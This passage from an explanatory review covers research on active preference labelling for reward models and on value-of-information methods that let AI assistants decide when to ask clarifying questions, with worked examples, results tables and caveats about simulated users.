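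Their success contrasts with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing pairs at random. One plausible reason is that the earlier experiment trained its language model directly on the chosen pairs. A reward model can learn a lot from a pair even if neither response is good enough for a language model to imitate. Asghari and colleagues use each judgement to improve the reward model first, then train the language model partly on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards.

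The method saves human labour while generating a similar amount of text in total. It generates about 32 responses per label, including those for training the language model, compared with about four for ordinary RLHF. With a tenth of the labels, it generates roughly 640,000 responses, compared with 800,000 for ordinary RLHF.

However, all the judgements came from a simulator, a larger reward model trained on real human feedback. It turned its scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learning method also assumes. Real annotators disagree in ways this formula does not describe. The same simulator measured the final win rates, so the experiment could not detect responses that it overrated.

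The report's headline 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate and extended both, which suggests that a million labels with their method would match a billion with ordinary RLHF. A billion labels is 5,000 times the largest dataset they used, so a small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the result.

The uncertainty estimates affect only which pairs get labels. A separate head, which outputs a point estimate, provides the rewards for training the language model. The method therefore uses uncertainty to learn faster, but it does nothing to make the finished model cautious.

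### Calculating whether to ask the user

A finished assistant can also calculate whether a question is worth the interruption. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their method for this REVOIR. In their tests on ambiguous questions, the assistant works as follows:

1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. Dividing by the total turns the ratings into weights.
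2. The model drafts an answer and rates it under each intent. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
3. The model proposes five questions. For each question, it imagines the reply that a user with each intent would give, revises the weights, drafts a new answer and rates it.
4. The assistant asks the best question if its value, after a penalty for long messages, exceeds the value of answering now.

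Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the assistant gives a weight of 0.7 to the user meaning the 1947 film and 0.3 to the 1994 remake. Naming only the 1947 actor has an expected score of 0.7. If asking which film the user means leads to a perfect answer but lowers the score by 0.1, the expected score is 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if an answer that names both actors would score 0.95 in either case, the assistant should give that answer without asking, because its uncertainty no longer affects what it should do.

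Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how much this distinction matters by building a version that values a question by how much it reduces uncertainty. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave about equally good answers but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

Like Russell and Wefald's simplified system, REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss questions that help only in combination.

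In the household tasks, REVOIR asked about two questions per task. The model trained to ask questions asked nearly ten and satisfied 44% of preferences. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% for simulated users whose own preferences were among the examples in the prompt, and 56.0% for new users. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, which put 22 questions to the user.

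These results depended heavily on how the assistant stored its uncertainty. One version kept six complete profiles of what the user might like. Another kept 16 separate preferences, such as butter instead of oil, each with its own probability. Without examples, the version with complete profiles satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, no better than a model that decided for itself when to ask. The version with separate probabilities reached 49–52% under the same rule for asking. Sixteen yes-or-no preferences allow 65,536 combinations, far more than six profiles can cover.

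### What the calculation costs

REVOIR needs no training, but it uses many more tokens in each conversation. The table shows results for ambiguous questions with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Questions asked | Tokens used | Quality of answer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 3.8 | 2,600 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, strictest limit on message length | 1.9 | 10,600 | 0.537 |
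| REVOIR, loosest limit | 5.6 | 21,500 | 0.553 |
| Model decides by a vote of 20 samples | 5.6 | 73,900 | 0.564 |

With the strictest limit, REVOIR used about four times as many tokens as the ordinary model and spared the user about two questions, or roughly 4,300 extra tokens per question, with almost no change in quality. At 100 tokens a second, generating the extra tokens one at a time would take about 32 seconds per conversation, although it could generate many of the simulated replies in parallel.

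Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat the price of tokens as negligible and count only the words the user has to read and write. REVOIR weighs the user's effort against a better answer but does not account for the time the user spends waiting for its calculation. A quick check could save some of that time. No question can be worth more than knowing the user's intent for certain, and the assistant can estimate that upper limit by drafting one answer per intent. If the limit is below the penalty for asking, the assistant can skip the simulated replies.

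The method also accounts for whether mistakes are easy to fix. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR with the loosest limit asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6, for a total of 3.9 questions and corrections. A rival method that kept asking until its uncertainty was low went from 3.9 questions to a total of 11.9 questions and corrections. Relying on later corrections makes sense for a factual answer, but not for deleting a user's only copy of a file.

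### More reasoning led to fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a model that thinks for longer is more likely to notice that a request is ambiguous. They ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, with a prompt that let it choose between asking a question and answering. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions. Its answers improved only slightly, and not steadily, as effort increased. Other reasoning models showed similar trends.

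Their explanation is that the models spend the extra tokens improving their answer rather than considering whether a question would help. An assistant can reason at length about how to delete old drafts safely without considering whether the user wants them gone. REVOIR also uses extra computation, but it makes the model compare several intents and imagine what it would do after each reply. In these tests, extra compute helped when the model spent it comparing different accounts of what the user wanted, but more compute alone did not restore caution.

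The finding describes how these models behaved with one kind of prompt, and different training could change that behavior. The users were also simulated, though in 72 of 89 cases human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory.

### Expensive questions

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. A language model gives a probability for each possible intent and predicts the replies to multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The assistant keeps asking the most valuable question until none is worth its penalty. The rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

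The assistant also took the stakes into account. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, with the same penalty per question. In the medical case, the assistant kept asking for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it.

The rule did worse when the penalty for asking questions was higher. The next table gives the average reward, after penalties, on the combined animal and medical tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The alternatives include asking a fixed number of questions, using a confidence threshold and never asking. Dong and colleagues chose the best alternative and its settings separately for each penalty.

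| Penalty per question | Value-of-information rule | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | -0.96 | 0 |

At the highest penalty, the rule earned less reward than the best alternative, which was never to ask. A system with accurate probabilities that asks only when it expects to gain should not lose on average, so the rule's estimates of the gain must have been too optimistic. Picking the question with the highest estimated value may have contributed, because it favours questions whose value the model overestimates, just as best-of-n sampling favours overrated responses. The model's stated probabilities were also less accurate for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals. A developer could reduce the problem by having the system ask only when the estimated gain exceeds the penalty by some margin, but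 would have to choose that margin by hand.

### Learning which questions to ask

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, move the calculation into training, much as AssistanceZero did with planning. Their assistant writes prompts for an image generator. They start from a detailed description of an image, hide some of the details and rewrite the rest as a short request. The assistant then questions a simulated user who knows the full description but reveals only what the assistant asks about, and who may run out of patience. The reward is the share of the hidden details that appear in the assistant's final prompt:

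recovered share = total weight of hidden details recovered / total weight of all hidden details

If the hidden details are a red car with weight 0.9, a cloudy sky with 0.3 and a cat with 0.3, finding out only about the car recovers 60% of the total weight, so the best single question is about the car. The trained assistant has learned which kinds of details usually matter, so it chooses a question without doing this calculation, storing a list of possible intents or simulating replies while the user waits.

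This study included real users, unlike the tests of REVOIR and of the rule by Dong and colleagues. In 456 sessions, 76 people tried to reproduce reference images with the assistant's help. They matched the images significantly better with the trained assistant than with the same 8-billion-parameter model before training. The trained assistant also asked significantly fewer questions, and people needed less time.

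REVOIR easily beat a model trained to ask, but the two methods also differed in what they learned from, so the result does not show that calculating at the time of the decision is better than training. Nobody has yet compared REVOIR with the assistant of Pranav M R and colleagues on the same tasks. Training suits a company that handles millions of similar requests, because the company does the computation only once. Calculating at the time of the decision can adapt to an unusual penalty or an unusually harmful mistake, if the assistant has a reasonable estimate of both.

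The image study also made the user's wishes unusually clear. Each participant had a picture to match, so every question had a right answer. Mistakes were easy to fix, as in the Minecraft game, so the results do not show whether the model would stop to ask before an irreversible action.
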